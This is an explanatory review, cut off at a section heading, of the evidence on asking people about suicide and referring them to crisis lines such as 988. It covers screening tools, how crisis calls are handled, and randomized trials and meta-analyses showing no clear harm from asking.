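# Asking about suicide and referring people to crisis lines: the evidence on effects, and what it implies for AI systems

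## What do asking and referring involve, and why is their effect on suicide hard to measure?

The usual advice to people who meet someone in distress is to ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide and to pass on the number of a crisis line, a service that people in crisis can reach by phone, text or chat to talk with a trained person. Both practices require few resources and are easy to teach. They aim to prevent death by suicide, which is rare enough that their effect on it is very hard to observe.

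Suppose Sam has been quiet for weeks, and on the way home he tells a friend, Ana, that everyone would get on fine without him. Ana asks, "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" Sam says that sometimes he is. Ana listens for a while, then tells him he can call or text 988, the US crisis number, at any hour, and offers to sit with him while he does.

Ana has asked a direct question, one that names suicide plainly. Sam's answer is a disclosure, which is a statement or clear hint, to a person or a machine, that he has suicidal thoughts. Telling him about 988 and encouraging him to use it is a referral, whether or not he calls. Some courses teach the public this sequence as QPR, short for "Question, Persuade, Refer". People sometimes compare it to CPR, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for AI developers and clinicians (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026). Many people hesitate to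 ask about suicide for fear of planting the idea, and researchers have run trials to test whether asking does so.

### Thoughts, attempts and deaths

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. It ranges from passive ideation, such as wishing to be dead or to fall asleep and not wake up, to active ideation, which is thinking of killing oneself. A suicide attempt is a non-fatal act of self-injury with some intent to die. People do not move through these stages in order, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that someone can move toward crisis and back within a single conversation.

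The main US figures on thoughts and attempts come from a yearly survey by the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees 988. For 2025, SAMHSA (2026) reported these numbers from the answers of more than 60,000 people:

| In the past year | Adults (18 and over) | Adolescents (12 to 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Had serious thoughts of suicide | 13.9 million (5.3%) | 2.6 million (10.3%) |
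| Made a suicide plan | 4.9 million (1.8%) | 1.3 million (5.1%) |
| Attempted suicide | 2.3 million (0.9%) | 738,000 (2.9%) |

These are self-reports from people living outside institutions. "Serious thoughts" is a narrower category than ideation, which also includes a passing wish to be dead.

Deaths are far rarer, with 48,824 in 2024 according to *Suicide Data and Statistics* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). For each person of any age who died that year, close to 300 adults reported serious thoughts of suicide and about 45 reported an attempt. The age-adjusted death rate was 13.7 per 100,000 people, according to *Suicide Deaths* from KFF, a health-policy research organization. The rate has changed little in years; *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) reports 14.2 for 2018 and 14.1 for 2023.

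### The usual question sets

Ana chose her own words, but clinicians and researchers mostly use fixed sets of questions. They often use them for screening, which means asking everyone in a group the same few questions, including people who don't seem at risk. Three sets appear often in the research.

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) has a short screener and a full version. In the screener, Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, the interviewer first asks about a wish to be dead and then about thoughts of killing oneself. If the answer to the second question is yes, the interviewer asks three more, on whether the person has thought about how, has had some intention of acting, and has a plan. If the answer is no, the interviewer skips those three. The last question, for everyone, is about suicidal behavior. *Resilience and its association with hopelessness,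 depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder*, a study in Nairobi, describes the four parts of the full scale. The interviewer grades the severity of ideation from 1 (a wish to be dead) to 5 (intent with a plan), then rates its intensity, for instance how often the thoughts come and how well the person can control them. The other two parts cover suicidal behavior, including attempts that the person broke off or someone else interrupted, and the physical harm from any actual attempt.

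The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) take less time. The official form, the National Institute of Mental Health's *Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, has four yes-or-no questions: whether the patient has recently wished to be dead, has felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead, has had thoughts of killing themselves in the past week, and has ever tried to kill themselves. A yes to any of these makes the screen positive and leads to a fifth question, about thoughts of suicide "right now". Hospitals use the ASQ on a large scale. At the medical center described in *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting*, staff asked all patients aged 12 and over these questions and logged 76,924 screenings in the first year.

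The ASQ agrees closely with the SIQ, an established questionnaire on suicidal ideation, but its accuracy figures don't measure how well it predicts suicide attempts or deaths. The review *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* reports that Horowitz and colleagues developed the ASQ for patients aged 10 to 21 by testing 17 candidate questions against the SIQ. The final four questions identified 96.9% of the young people whom the SIQ flagged (the sensitivity) and gave a negative result for 87.6% of those it did not flag (the specificity).

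The third instrument is the ninth item of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. It asks how often, over the last two weeks, the person has been bothered by "thoughts that you would be better off dead" or of hurting themselves. The options run from "not at all" to "nearly every day", and researchers commonly count anything above "not at all" as ideation, as in *A Bayesian network analysis of psychosocial risk and protective factors*. Because the item combines two different thoughts, someone who thinks about self-injury but has no wish to die will also endorse it. The item and an interview can also identify different people. In *Pilot mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of aviators, six participants endorsed item 9 and an interview identified three with current suicidal thoughts, but only two people were in both groups. The numbers are tiny, but they show why a rate of "suicidal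 ideation" is hard to interpret without knowing which question was used.

### What happens when someone contacts 988

Suppose Sam does call the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centers. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes what happens next. A menu first offers him the local service, the Spanish-language service, or the separate line for veterans. If he picks the local service, the system sends his call to a center near his approximate location. (It routes texts by area code and chats by the zip code the user enters.) If nobody at the local center answers within about two minutes, or five for a text or chat, the contact passes to a national backup center, where counselors know less about services in his area. Callers waited 31 to 39 seconds on average, depending on the month, while monthly average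 waits for texts ranged from 44 seconds to over 12 minutes.

988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counselors to ask about suicide in every conversation. Under its supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, they must ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today, though counselors may rephrase both questions. The guide recommends asking within roughly the first five minutes, or the first five to seven messages, in case an attempt is already under way.

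If Sam says yes to the first question, the counselor assesses his safety, covering his desire to die, his intent, his capability of acting on it, and the "buffers" that hold him back. The counselor does this mostly by listening to his account and filling in what is missing. They then make a safety plan, ideally in writing, that covers his warning signs, ways to cope or distract himself, friends and professionals he can turn to, and steps to make his surroundings safer. The counselor may refer him to a local clinic or a mobile crisis team, and closes by offering a follow-up contact (a planned call or message) if he needs it. If Ana had called about Sam herself, the counselor might have tried to bring him into a three-way conversation.

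In a few contacts, the counselor believes that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future. The counselor must then first try to agree with the person on the least invasive step that would keep them safe. Sending police or an ambulance without consent is a last resort, for when the person cannot or will not help keep themselves safe or an attempt is in progress. Researchers call sending emergency services, with or without consent, active rescue, and it can itself do harm. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, collected reports from centers in the network for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023. These centers dispatched emergency services on 38,759 of 1,968,317 answered calls, or 2.0%. The person had not consented in at least 16,402 cases, about 0.8% of answered calls, and in some others the records do not show whether they had.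 Drapeau works for the network's administrator, and the number of centers reporting fell from 92 to 20 over the period, so the 2% is a reasonable guide to scale but not a precise national rate.

The 988 line received 23.3 million contacts between its launch in July 2022 and March 2026 (15.8 million calls, 4.2 million texts and 3.4 million chats), according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Since late 2025 the monthly total has often approached or passed 700,000. In July 2025 the government closed the dedicated service for LGBTQ youth, which had taken a tenth of all contacts, but total volume still rose 23% in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines*. The health department is now restoring that service, as KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line* (2026) reports. The number of contacts is not the number of suicidal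 people helped, because one person may call many times and many callers are distressed but not suicidal. The total also leaves out about 3 million calls transferred to the veterans' line and all contacts with hotline centers outside the network, which make up more than half of such centers.

### Why researchers rarely count deaths

A randomized trial would be the most reliable way to find out whether asking or referring prevents suicide. Researchers randomly assign people to receive the practice or not, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. Any later difference in deaths is due either to the practice or to chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how much chance might have contributed.

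The trouble is the number of people this takes. Say that 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year and that a practice would cut this by 20%, to 11.2. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, at the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. With p₁ and p₂ as the two death rates, the standard formula for the number needed in each group is

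n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power. Putting in 0.00014 and 0.000112 gives about 2.5 million people per group, or 5 million in all, followed for a year.

Among people whose risk is 1% a year, the same formula gives about 35,000 per group, which is enormous but conceivable. The expected deaths are the same in both cases, roughly 350 in one group and 280 in the other. A trial needs a certain number of deaths, and the base rate determines how many people researchers must follow to observe them. A yearly risk of 1% is plausible. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. But a result from such a group may not apply to someone like Sam, whose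 risk nobody has assessed.

Smaller trials are possible, but their estimates are imprecise. In a trial with 100,000 people per group, for example, 14 might die by suicide without the practice and 11 with it, an apparent reduction of 21%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that are plausible given the data, would run from 64% fewer deaths to 73% more. With 350 deaths without the practice and 280 with it, the interval would run from 6% to 32% fewer. So a small trial that finds "no significant difference" in suicides has usually ruled out very little.

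So researchers measure more common outcomes. To detect a 20% reduction among US adults in general, a trial would need, by the formula, about 39,000 people per group if the outcome is a suicide attempt and about 6,300 if it is serious thoughts of suicide. Trials can be much smaller when the outcome is very common and the expected effect is large. *Effect of a Motivational Interviewing–Based Intervention on Initiation of Mental Health Treatment*, a trial with suicidal adolescents, needed only 66 per group because the researchers expected half of the comparison group to start treatment and were looking for a difference of 25 percentage points.

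Researchers who measure suicidal thoughts must then infer the effect on suicide deaths. Nearly everyone who has suicidal thoughts survives the year, so a practice could ease those thoughts in many people and do nothing for the few who would have died. Some researchers count deaths together with other outcomes instead. *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk* combined suicide deaths with later emergency visits for suicidal thoughts or attempts. The visits are bound to outnumber the deaths, however, and a return visit can mean either that a patient got worse or that a patient had learned to seek help.

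### Why a fall in distress after a call proves little

Much of the evidence on crisis lines comes from before-and-after comparisons rather than randomized trials. Researchers measure the same people before and after a contact, with no comparison group. Distress usually falls, but it would probably have fallen without the contact too.

Suppose Sam's distress, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 4 on three days out of four and 8 on the fourth, so his average is 5. He calls only on a bad day, so his "before" score is always 8. A researcher who phones him on a random day some weeks later will find, on average, a 5. Sam appears to have improved by three points, but he would have appeared to improve just as much if nobody had answered his call. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people enter a study because they are at an extreme, their next measurement tends to be closer to their usual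 level. This affects studies of crisis lines more than studies of most services, because people contact crisis lines when they feel worst.

A comparison group of equally distressed people who did not call would show how much of the fall would have happened without the call, but such people are hard to find. Comparing callers with the general public would instead understate the line's benefit, because callers were at higher risk to begin with and may die by suicide more often even if the line helps them. Randomization would deal with both problems, but a center could not ethically leave half its callers unanswered to compare deaths. Researchers can randomize parts of the service, such as the training counselors receive or whether a caller gets a follow-up contact.

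## Does asking about suicide cause suicidal thoughts or distress?

Asking about suicide probably does not cause suicidal thoughts or distress in most people. In randomized trials, people who answered questions about suicide were, on average, no more suicidal or distressed afterwards than people who answered other questions about their health. But the trials do not rule out a modest rise in suicidal thoughts, and in several studies a minority of participants felt worse after being asked.

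### How common the worry is

Many people fear that asking someone whether they are thinking of killing themselves could give them the idea or strengthen thoughts they already have. Harm caused by an assessment or by help itself is called an iatrogenic effect. In *Belief in suicide prevention myths and its effect on helping*, a nationally representative survey of Australian adults, 30.5% agreed that asking someone about suicide risks making them start thinking about it.

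Many health professionals believe that asking about suicide can prompt suicidal thoughts or behavior. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites one survey in which 23% of 170 German primary-care physicians said they would not assess suicide risk in elderly depressed patients, for fear of encouraging suicidal thoughts, and another in which a third of 103 English general practitioners believed that questions about suicidal behavior could induce thoughts of self-harm. In *Physicians' Characteristics Associated with Exploring Suicide Risk among Patients with Depression*, only 9.5% of 1,249 French general practitioners agreed with a narrower claim, that questioning a patient who already has suicidal ideas can trigger suicidal behavior. Specialist training does not reliably remove the belief. In *Cross-sectional study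 of attitudes about suicide among psychiatrists in Shanghai*, most psychiatrists thought that talking with someone about suicide raises the person's risk of suicidal behavior. In *Suicide myths and preparedness to help among staff at home care*, a Swedish survey, only 41% of care staff rejected the idea that asking can evoke suicidal thoughts.

Questionnaires may understate how much practitioners worry that asking about suicide will give patients the idea. In *Practitioners' perspective*, a study of cancer-care staff, one participant rejected this myth in the questionnaire but admitted in an interview to worrying about it. Another gave the fear as a reason for not asking at all. Some patients share this worry. *How is suicide risk assessed in healthcare settings in the UK?* reports a survey of 101 general-practice patients in North London, in which a quarter did not like questions about suicide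 and one in five believed that talking about it in primary care may make self-harm more likely.

The same fear affects research. According to *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65% of ethics committee members in a 2015 survey were concerned that suicide research might worsen participants' risk. The 33 researchers who answered the survey in *Dealing with Ethical Concerns in Suicide Research* said that committees were mostly concerned about possible harm to participants and the researchers' responsibilities towards them. Dazzi and colleagues call this a Catch-22, because committees want evidence that studies will not cause distress before they approve the ones that could provide it.

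### The school trial

The most cited trial is by Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*. They gave two surveys, two days apart, to 2,342 pupils at six high schools in New York State. The pupils were 13 to 19 years old, according to Wellbery (2005), in *School Suicide Screening Does Not Promote Suicidal Thoughts*.

The researchers randomized whole classes. The first survey included questions about suicidal ideation and past attempts for 1,172 pupils and omitted them for the other 1,170. Both versions covered depression, alcohol and drugs, so the trial measured the effect of adding suicide questions to a mental health survey, not the effect of asking compared with saying nothing. Pupils rated their mood at the beginning and end of the first survey and at the start of the second. The researchers then asked everyone about suicidal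 thoughts, including whether they had had any since the first survey.

| Outcome | First survey had suicide questions | First survey had none | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress right after the first survey (mean, scale from −12 to 60) | 5.5 | 5.1 | .66 |
| Distress two days later (mean) | 4.3 | 3.9 | .41 |
| Depressive feelings | 13.3% | 11.0% | .19 |
| Suicidal ideation since the first survey | 4.7% | 3.9% | .49 |

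All four differences are slightly in the direction of harm, but chance could easily produce differences of this size. A fifth result is very slightly in the opposite direction. Psychiatric News reported that pupils who had already answered suicide questions averaged 6.5 on a standard 0-to-90 questionnaire about suicidal ideation, while the others averaged 6.6.

How large a harm could the trial have missed? For the difference between two percentages, a rough 95% confidence interval is

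(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

Over the next two days, 4.7% of the 1,172 pupils who were asked about suicide had suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the 1,170 in the comparison group. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.8 to +2.4. Per thousand pupils, that ranges from eight fewer having suicidal thoughts to 24 more, against the 39 who would have had them anyway. The trial is therefore good evidence that asking does not cause suicidal thoughts in one pupil out of ten, or even one out of thirty, but poor evidence against a relative increase of a third or a half.

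The real interval is probably wider, because the formula treats the pupils as if the researchers had randomized them individually. Classmates share friends, teachers and experiences, so 2,342 pupils in classes provide less information than 2,342 unconnected pupils would. The formula implies a P value of about .34, but the published value is .49. If the grouping into classes explains that difference, the interval is closer to −1.5 to +3.1 points.

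The finding on distress is firmer. Two days later the groups differed by 0.4 points on a 72-point scale, and the same kind of calculation gives a range of about −0.4 to +1.2 for the true difference. Pupils' scores had a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 9 points. Even if accounting for the grouping of pupils into classes doubled the width of that range, a lasting rise of more than two points would be unlikely.

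Gould and colleagues also looked at the pupils whom the questions might hurt most, those with depressive symptoms, substance use problems or a past suicide attempt. None of these groups did worse after the suicide questions. Compared with similar pupils who had not seen the questions, depressed pupils appeared less distressed (P = .01) and pupils with a past attempt appeared less suicidal (P = .02). Among the 544 pupils with elevated depressive symptoms, 18.9% of those who had answered the suicide questions expressed suicidal ideation, compared with 23.8% of those who had not. Gould suggested to Psychiatric News that the question "may have been a relief" to pupils who were afraid to raise the subject themselves.

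That may be right, but the evidence is thin. Three subgroups and two outcomes make at least six comparisons, and each added comparison makes it more likely that one or two will look significant by chance. The difference in ideation among depressed pupils is also imprecise. If those pupils were split evenly between the two groups, the confidence interval runs from about 12 points lower to 2 points higher. The subgroup results do make a large harm to vulnerable pupils look unlikely, which matters more here than whether the questions helped.

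Few other trials have tested this in young people. Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents*, reviewed the evidence for the US Preventive Services Task Force, which makes recommendations on screening. They found two trials of possible harms from suicide screening, both in high schools and of "fair" quality, with 2,675 participants in total. Neither showed a difference in distress, mood or suicidal thoughts. One is evidently Gould's, which accounts for seven-eighths of the participants.

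### Trials with adults

Sam is an adult who has been low for weeks, so a trial by Crawford and colleagues comes closer to his situation. Shaughnessy (2012) summarizes it in *Asking About Suicide Doesn't Trigger Suicidal Ideation*. The researchers enrolled 443 patients from four London general practices who had screened positive for depression. Their average age was 48.5, and 69% were women. In telephone interviews straight after enrollment, the researchers asked one randomly chosen group six questions about suicidal ideation and the other group six questions about general health and lifestyle. They told everyone that the study was about health and emotional problems, to mask its purpose.

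Two weeks later the researchers followed up 79.2% of the patients. In one group 28.0% said they had felt that life was not worth living, compared with 24.1% in the other. The difference was not statistically significant. The only suicide attempt was by a patient who had answered the lifestyle questions.

Crawford and colleagues planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in such feelings, from 30% of patients to 45%. O'Halloran (2013), in *Is this a non-inferiority trial?*, objected that this was the wrong target because the trial was meant to show that screening is no worse than not screening. A trial of that kind, called a non-inferiority trial, needs a margin, which is the largest harm the researchers would consider acceptable. O'Halloran thought a 50% margin was very generous, and the results probably did not rule out even a rise that large.

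A rough calculation supports the objection. It assumes that the 28.0% belongs to the patients who answered the suicide questions, which is the reading least favorable to asking, and that the groups were about equal in size at follow-up. The difference is then 3.9 percentage points, with an interval from about −5 to +13. The upper end would be an increase of roughly half over the other group's 24.1%.

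This matters because the trial is the only evidence that O'Connor, Perdue and colleagues (2023) found on whether suicide screening harms adults in primary care. Their review, *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults*, was a companion review for the same task force.

In *Is suicide assessment harmful to participants?*, Harris and Goh tested much heavier questioning. In a double-blind trial, they randomly assigned 122 people to a suicide scale plus "intensive death-related questions", and 137 people to a quality-of-life scale. Both groups also answered questions about depression, loneliness and social support. The people asked about suicide ranged from nonsuicidal to highly suicidal. Harris and Goh measured mood immediately before and after the questions and found no difference between the groups. They also found no change in mood among the suicidal participants.

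With groups of this size, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, so they could have missed a small effect on mood. They measured mood only at the time of the questionnaire, and the abstract doesn't report whether suicidal thoughts increased over the following days. Participants with depressive symptoms lost some positive mood in both groups, which suggests that a long questionnaire about depression and loneliness can lower a depressed person's mood whether or not it mentions suicide.

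Asking people about self-injury that involves no wish to die raises a similar worry, but there is less evidence about its effects. Lloyd-Richardson, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury*, note a lack of empirical evidence that such questions do harm. They still advise researchers who run online surveys to put a "distract button" that leads to a neutral news page on every page, partly to reassure ethics committees. The lack of evidence of harm is only mildly comforting, because few people have looked for it. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues later compared people who had answered questions about suicidal behavior or self-injury with people who had not, and found no significant effect on self-injury.

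### What the reviews add

Polihronis and colleagues' analysis is the most recent of four reviews of this research. The earliest, by Dazzi and colleagues, is a short editorial that describes the studies one by one. The other two, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann, 2017) and *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018), are meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies into one estimate.

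| Review | Studies | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Dazzi and colleagues | 13 papers from 2001 to 2013, not pooled | No paper found a significant rise in suicidal ideation |
| DeCou and Schumann | 13 articles, pooled | No significant harm |
| Blades and colleagues | 18 studies, pooled | Slightly less ideation afterwards (g = −0.13) and lower odds of suicidal behavior (odds ratio 0.714) |
| Polihronis and colleagues | 17 studies, 8 of them pooled | No significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behavior, self-injury or distress |

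None of the four review teams found harm, and two thought that asking might help. But the teams drew on much the same small pool of research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings. The suggestion of a benefit also looks weaker on inspection.

Several of the studies in Dazzi and colleagues' review tested forms of help that involve talking about suicide, rather than the effect of asking about it. In one, telephone counselors talked with 101 suicidal adolescents, whose state of mind improved during the session. In another, people who had attempted suicide got telephone interviews at four and eight months that aimed to increase their motivation for treatment. A third tested a telephone call one month after an attempt, with 605 participants, and a fourth tested a school education program about suicide. Improvement after a counseling call is little evidence of whether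 the question itself is safe. The study that prompted the editorial has a similar limit, because the bereaved parents in it answered questions about their child's suicide, which most valued doing, but not about suicidal thoughts of their own.

The editorial also misreports the school trial. Dazzi and colleagues write that pupils who answered the suicide questions had significantly lower distress than the control group, with a P value of .01, but that P value is for the depressed pupils only. Across all pupils, distress was very slightly, but not significantly, higher after the suicide questions. They also write that the control group got no "sensitive questions", although those pupils answered questions about depression and drug use.

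Blades and colleagues found that suicidal ideation fell by about an eighth of a standard deviation (the g in the table is Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations). The Mental Elf's summary of the paper, *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help*, reports that this fall comes from before-and-after comparisons in four samples (3,699 people), and that exposure to suicide-related content made no difference to ideation in the seven samples with a comparison group (7,398 people).

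People who answered the questions did not improve more than people who didn't, as they should have if asking reduced suicidal thoughts. Most of the fall is more likely due to regression to the mean and whatever else changed between the two measurements. The finding that adolescents improved almost twice as much as adults has the same weakness and, according to The Mental Elf, rests on one sample of 89 adolescents.

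The result for suicidal behavior does come from studies with comparison groups, covering four samples and 5,261 participants. The odds ratio was 0.714, which means that the odds of suicidal behavior were about 29% lower among people exposed to suicide-related content than in the comparison groups. That would be a remarkable effect for a few survey questions, but the category is broader than that, and the search terms that Blades and colleagues used included "program" and "contact". The result is reassuring about harm, though trials of screening are needed to show whether it prevents attempts.

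Polihronis and colleagues asked the narrowest question, and their review is the most useful guide. They pooled only studies that compared people who had answered questions about suicide with people who had not, and looked at both immediate and later outcomes. Their strongest evidence came from eight randomized trials, all with a low or unclear risk of bias. They found neither harmful effects nor benefits, but wrote that a firm conclusion would need more trials with a low risk of bias. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* makes a stronger claim, that the data "overwhelmingly demonstrate the exact opposite" of the fear that asking is harmful.

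### Asking again and again

Asking about suicide once may be harmless even if asking every day is not. Patients in treatment hear the question many times, and participants in some studies hear it several times a day.

The older studies followed patients over months or years. In *What's the harm in asking about suicidal ideation?*, Mathias, Furr and colleagues questioned adolescents every six months for up to two years. According to Dazzi and colleagues, all of them had previously been psychiatric inpatients. Those who were most suicidal at the start improved most by the end, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even without the questions. Only 54 adolescents completed all five assessments.

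A study by Reynolds and colleagues (also described by Dazzi and colleagues) measured the immediate effect of assessment sessions on 63 women with a history of suicide attempts and borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable emotions and relationships. Every four months for two years, the women rated how suicidal they felt at the beginning and end of a session. Across 764 sessions, the ratings rose in 125 (16.4%), fell in 134 (17.5%) and stayed the same in the remaining two-thirds.

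Forty-four of the women had at least one session in which their rating went up. This is unsurprising because they averaged about 12 sessions each, and with a 16% chance of a rise each time, nearly nine in ten women would have at least one. Increases and decreases were about equally common, so there is no sign that the assessment generally raised or lowered ratings. Some of the individual increases may still have been real reactions to it.

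More recent studies use ecological momentary assessment, in which participants answer short surveys on their phones during daily life. The best comparison comes from a randomized trial by Law and colleagues, reported in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*. For 14 days, one group answered surveys that included questions about suicide, while another answered surveys that asked about negative experiences but not suicide. The groups did not differ in suicidal ideation, attempts or self-harm, whether or not participants had borderline personality disorder. In another study, researchers examined how survey frequency affected 101 adults who had had active suicidal thoughts in the past week and found no harm.

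In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) followed 83 outpatients with mood disorders in three Chinese cities. Most were adolescents or young adults, and all had thought about suicide in the previous two weeks. Three times a day, for 14 or 28 days, their phones prompted them to rate how much they wanted to die or end their life at that moment. The ratings fell slightly as the surveys went on.

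Patients varied around this average. Chen and colleagues estimated a separate trend for each person, with a mean of −0.03 per survey and a standard deviation of 0.04. If these trends follow a bell curve, suicidal thoughts grew more severe over the study in a little under a quarter of the patients. Suicidal thoughts rise and fall anyway and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the surveys caused these increases or the slight average fall. The patients also had a safety plan, and if one of them reported strong suicidal thoughts, a member of the research team contacted them within 15 minutes.

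*Don't Miss the Moment*, a systematic review of momentary surveys in suicide research, found no evidence that they increase suicidal thoughts, but called its conclusions "tentative at best" because few studies had tested for this and most lacked control groups. People also tend to report more suicidal ideation in momentary surveys than when they look back later. The surveys may catch brief thoughts that people later forget, or the prompts may cause some of the thoughts.

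Adults worry most about children, and until recently there was little evidence on those under 12. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* summarizes a 2026 study by Hennefield and colleagues, which followed 192 children aged 8 to 12 in Missouri for a year. The researchers gave an adapted online version of the ASQ monthly to the 68 children with no history of suicidal thoughts and weekly to the 124 with such a history. In the group with no history, 1.6% of screens were positive, compared with 7% in the other group. Children who completed more surveys did not have significantly more positive screens.

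In the lower-risk group, the odds of a positive screen rose by an estimated 4% with each step in study time (odds ratio 1.04, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.09), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = .067). In the higher-risk group, the odds ratio was 0.99 (0.98 to 1.00). The 4% increase compounds, so its size over a year depends on the length of a step. If the step is one week, as the variable name "survey week" suggests, the odds would be nearly eight times higher after 52 weeks. If it is one monthly survey, they would be about 60% higher after a year.

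The trend is weak evidence of harm, however. With 68 children and about three-quarters of the surveys complete, a rate of 1.6% is roughly ten positive screens, so two or three children could have produced it. Suicidal thoughts also become more common as children approach adolescence, and although the researchers adjusted for age, they had no comparison group of children who weren't asked the questions. A separate analysis using Bayes factors, which weigh the evidence for no effect against the evidence for an effect, favored no effect. But the original worry is about children like these, with no known suicidal thoughts, and the study cannot settle whether the questions harm them. Hennefield and colleagues say that they "want to be careful about claiming no risk". They also conclude that the benefits of screening outweigh the risks, although the study did not measure benefits.

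### The people who feel worse

Several studies suggest that asking about suicide upsets some people and relieves about as many others. The average effect would then be zero, as it would be if the question affected nobody.

Biddle and colleagues, whose work Dazzi and colleagues summarize, combined four interview studies with 63 adults and adolescents who had a history of self-harm or suicidal feelings. Participants rated their emotional state before and after the interview. Their ratings improved in 36 cases (57%) and worsened in 14 (22%). Most of those who felt worse said the interview had reminded them of past or current difficulties or made them focus on these, or that they felt ashamed or embarrassed. Several expected the feeling to pass. Some people thought taking part had been worthwhile even though their scores did not improve. However, these were long conversations about painful events,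 and answering one direct question from a friend is much less demanding.

Harris and Goh found a similar division, with 24% of participants reacting negatively to the survey, 20% positively and the rest neutrally. Depressive symptoms predicted a worse mood afterwards, but being suicidal did not. They also found signs that participants shaped their comments to please the researchers, so positive comments in a debriefing are not strong evidence that an assessment helped people.

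Repeated surveys produce such reactions too. Four of Chen and colleagues' 83 patients described distress. One said that the questionnaire drew attention to negative emotions and perhaps amplified them, and two disliked feeling monitored. For *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had taken part in a long study of this kind. Some said that a prompt had occasionally triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts. The researchers found no evidence that prompts had triggered suicidal actions, but 16 people are too few to rule this out.

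These percentages count everyone who felt worse after an assessment, including any who would have felt worse anyway, so they don't measure how many people the question harmed. In the trial by Harris and Goh, people with depressive symptoms lost some positive mood whether or not they had seen the suicide questions. Most of the studies that recorded individual reactions had no comparison group to show whether the questions caused the change.

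An indirect check in the school trial gives no support to the idea that large opposite reactions cancelled out in the average. If suicide questions made some pupils much worse and others much better, distress scores should be more spread out among pupils who answered them. But the standard deviation right after the first survey was 9.7 among these pupils and 10.0 among the others, and two days later it was 9.0 against 9.4. The check isn't decisive, because a question that comforts distressed pupils and unsettles calm ones would bring the scores closer together.

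### "No harm found" and "harm excluded"

To rule out a harm, researchers have to define the smallest harm that would matter and then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. Most of these trials were not designed to do this.

Suppose 4% of pupils have suicidal thoughts over two days, as in the school trial, and researchers want to rule out an increase of more than one percentage point. If the questions have no effect, a trial with 80% power would need about 6,000 pupils per group, roughly five times as many as Gould and colleagues had. Ruling out an increase of more than half a point would take about 24,000 per group. Randomizing by class would increase both numbers.

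O'Connor and colleagues describe a suicide prevention trial that found an effect of this size. It included 18,882 adults whose answers to item 9 of the PHQ-9 suggested a raised risk of suicide. One group was offered brief online training in coping skills, and its rate of suicide attempts was 29% higher than under usual care. The training looked harmless, and a trial with a few hundred people would almost certainly have found "no significant difference". The trial tested online training, not asking about suicide, so its result is not evidence that asking does harm.

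An ethics committee can also demand too much proof that asking is safe. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a commentator who argued that committees should bear in mind that one participant might attempt suicide after answering questions about it, since this can't be ruled out. No study of any size could rule it out, even for a questionnaire about sleep, because some people at high risk will make an attempt in any given month, whatever a researcher says to them.

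The research conditions also limit the conclusion. Ethics committees had approved all the studies that Blades and colleagues pooled, and The Mental Elf points out that participants therefore probably had safeguards, such as somebody to contact if the questions upset them. Researchers asked carefully worded questions of people who had agreed to answer them. None of the trials tested the effect of being asked by a worried friend or a chatbot.

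The evidence nearly rules out the possibility that asking about suicide causes a noticeable increase in distress on average. It also rules out a large effect on suicidal thoughts, but asking could still slightly increase or decrease them. A slight risk might be worth taking if asking uncovers suicidal thoughts that would otherwise stay hidden and leads to effective help, but not if it does neither.

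## What does the answer reveal, and does asking lower risk?

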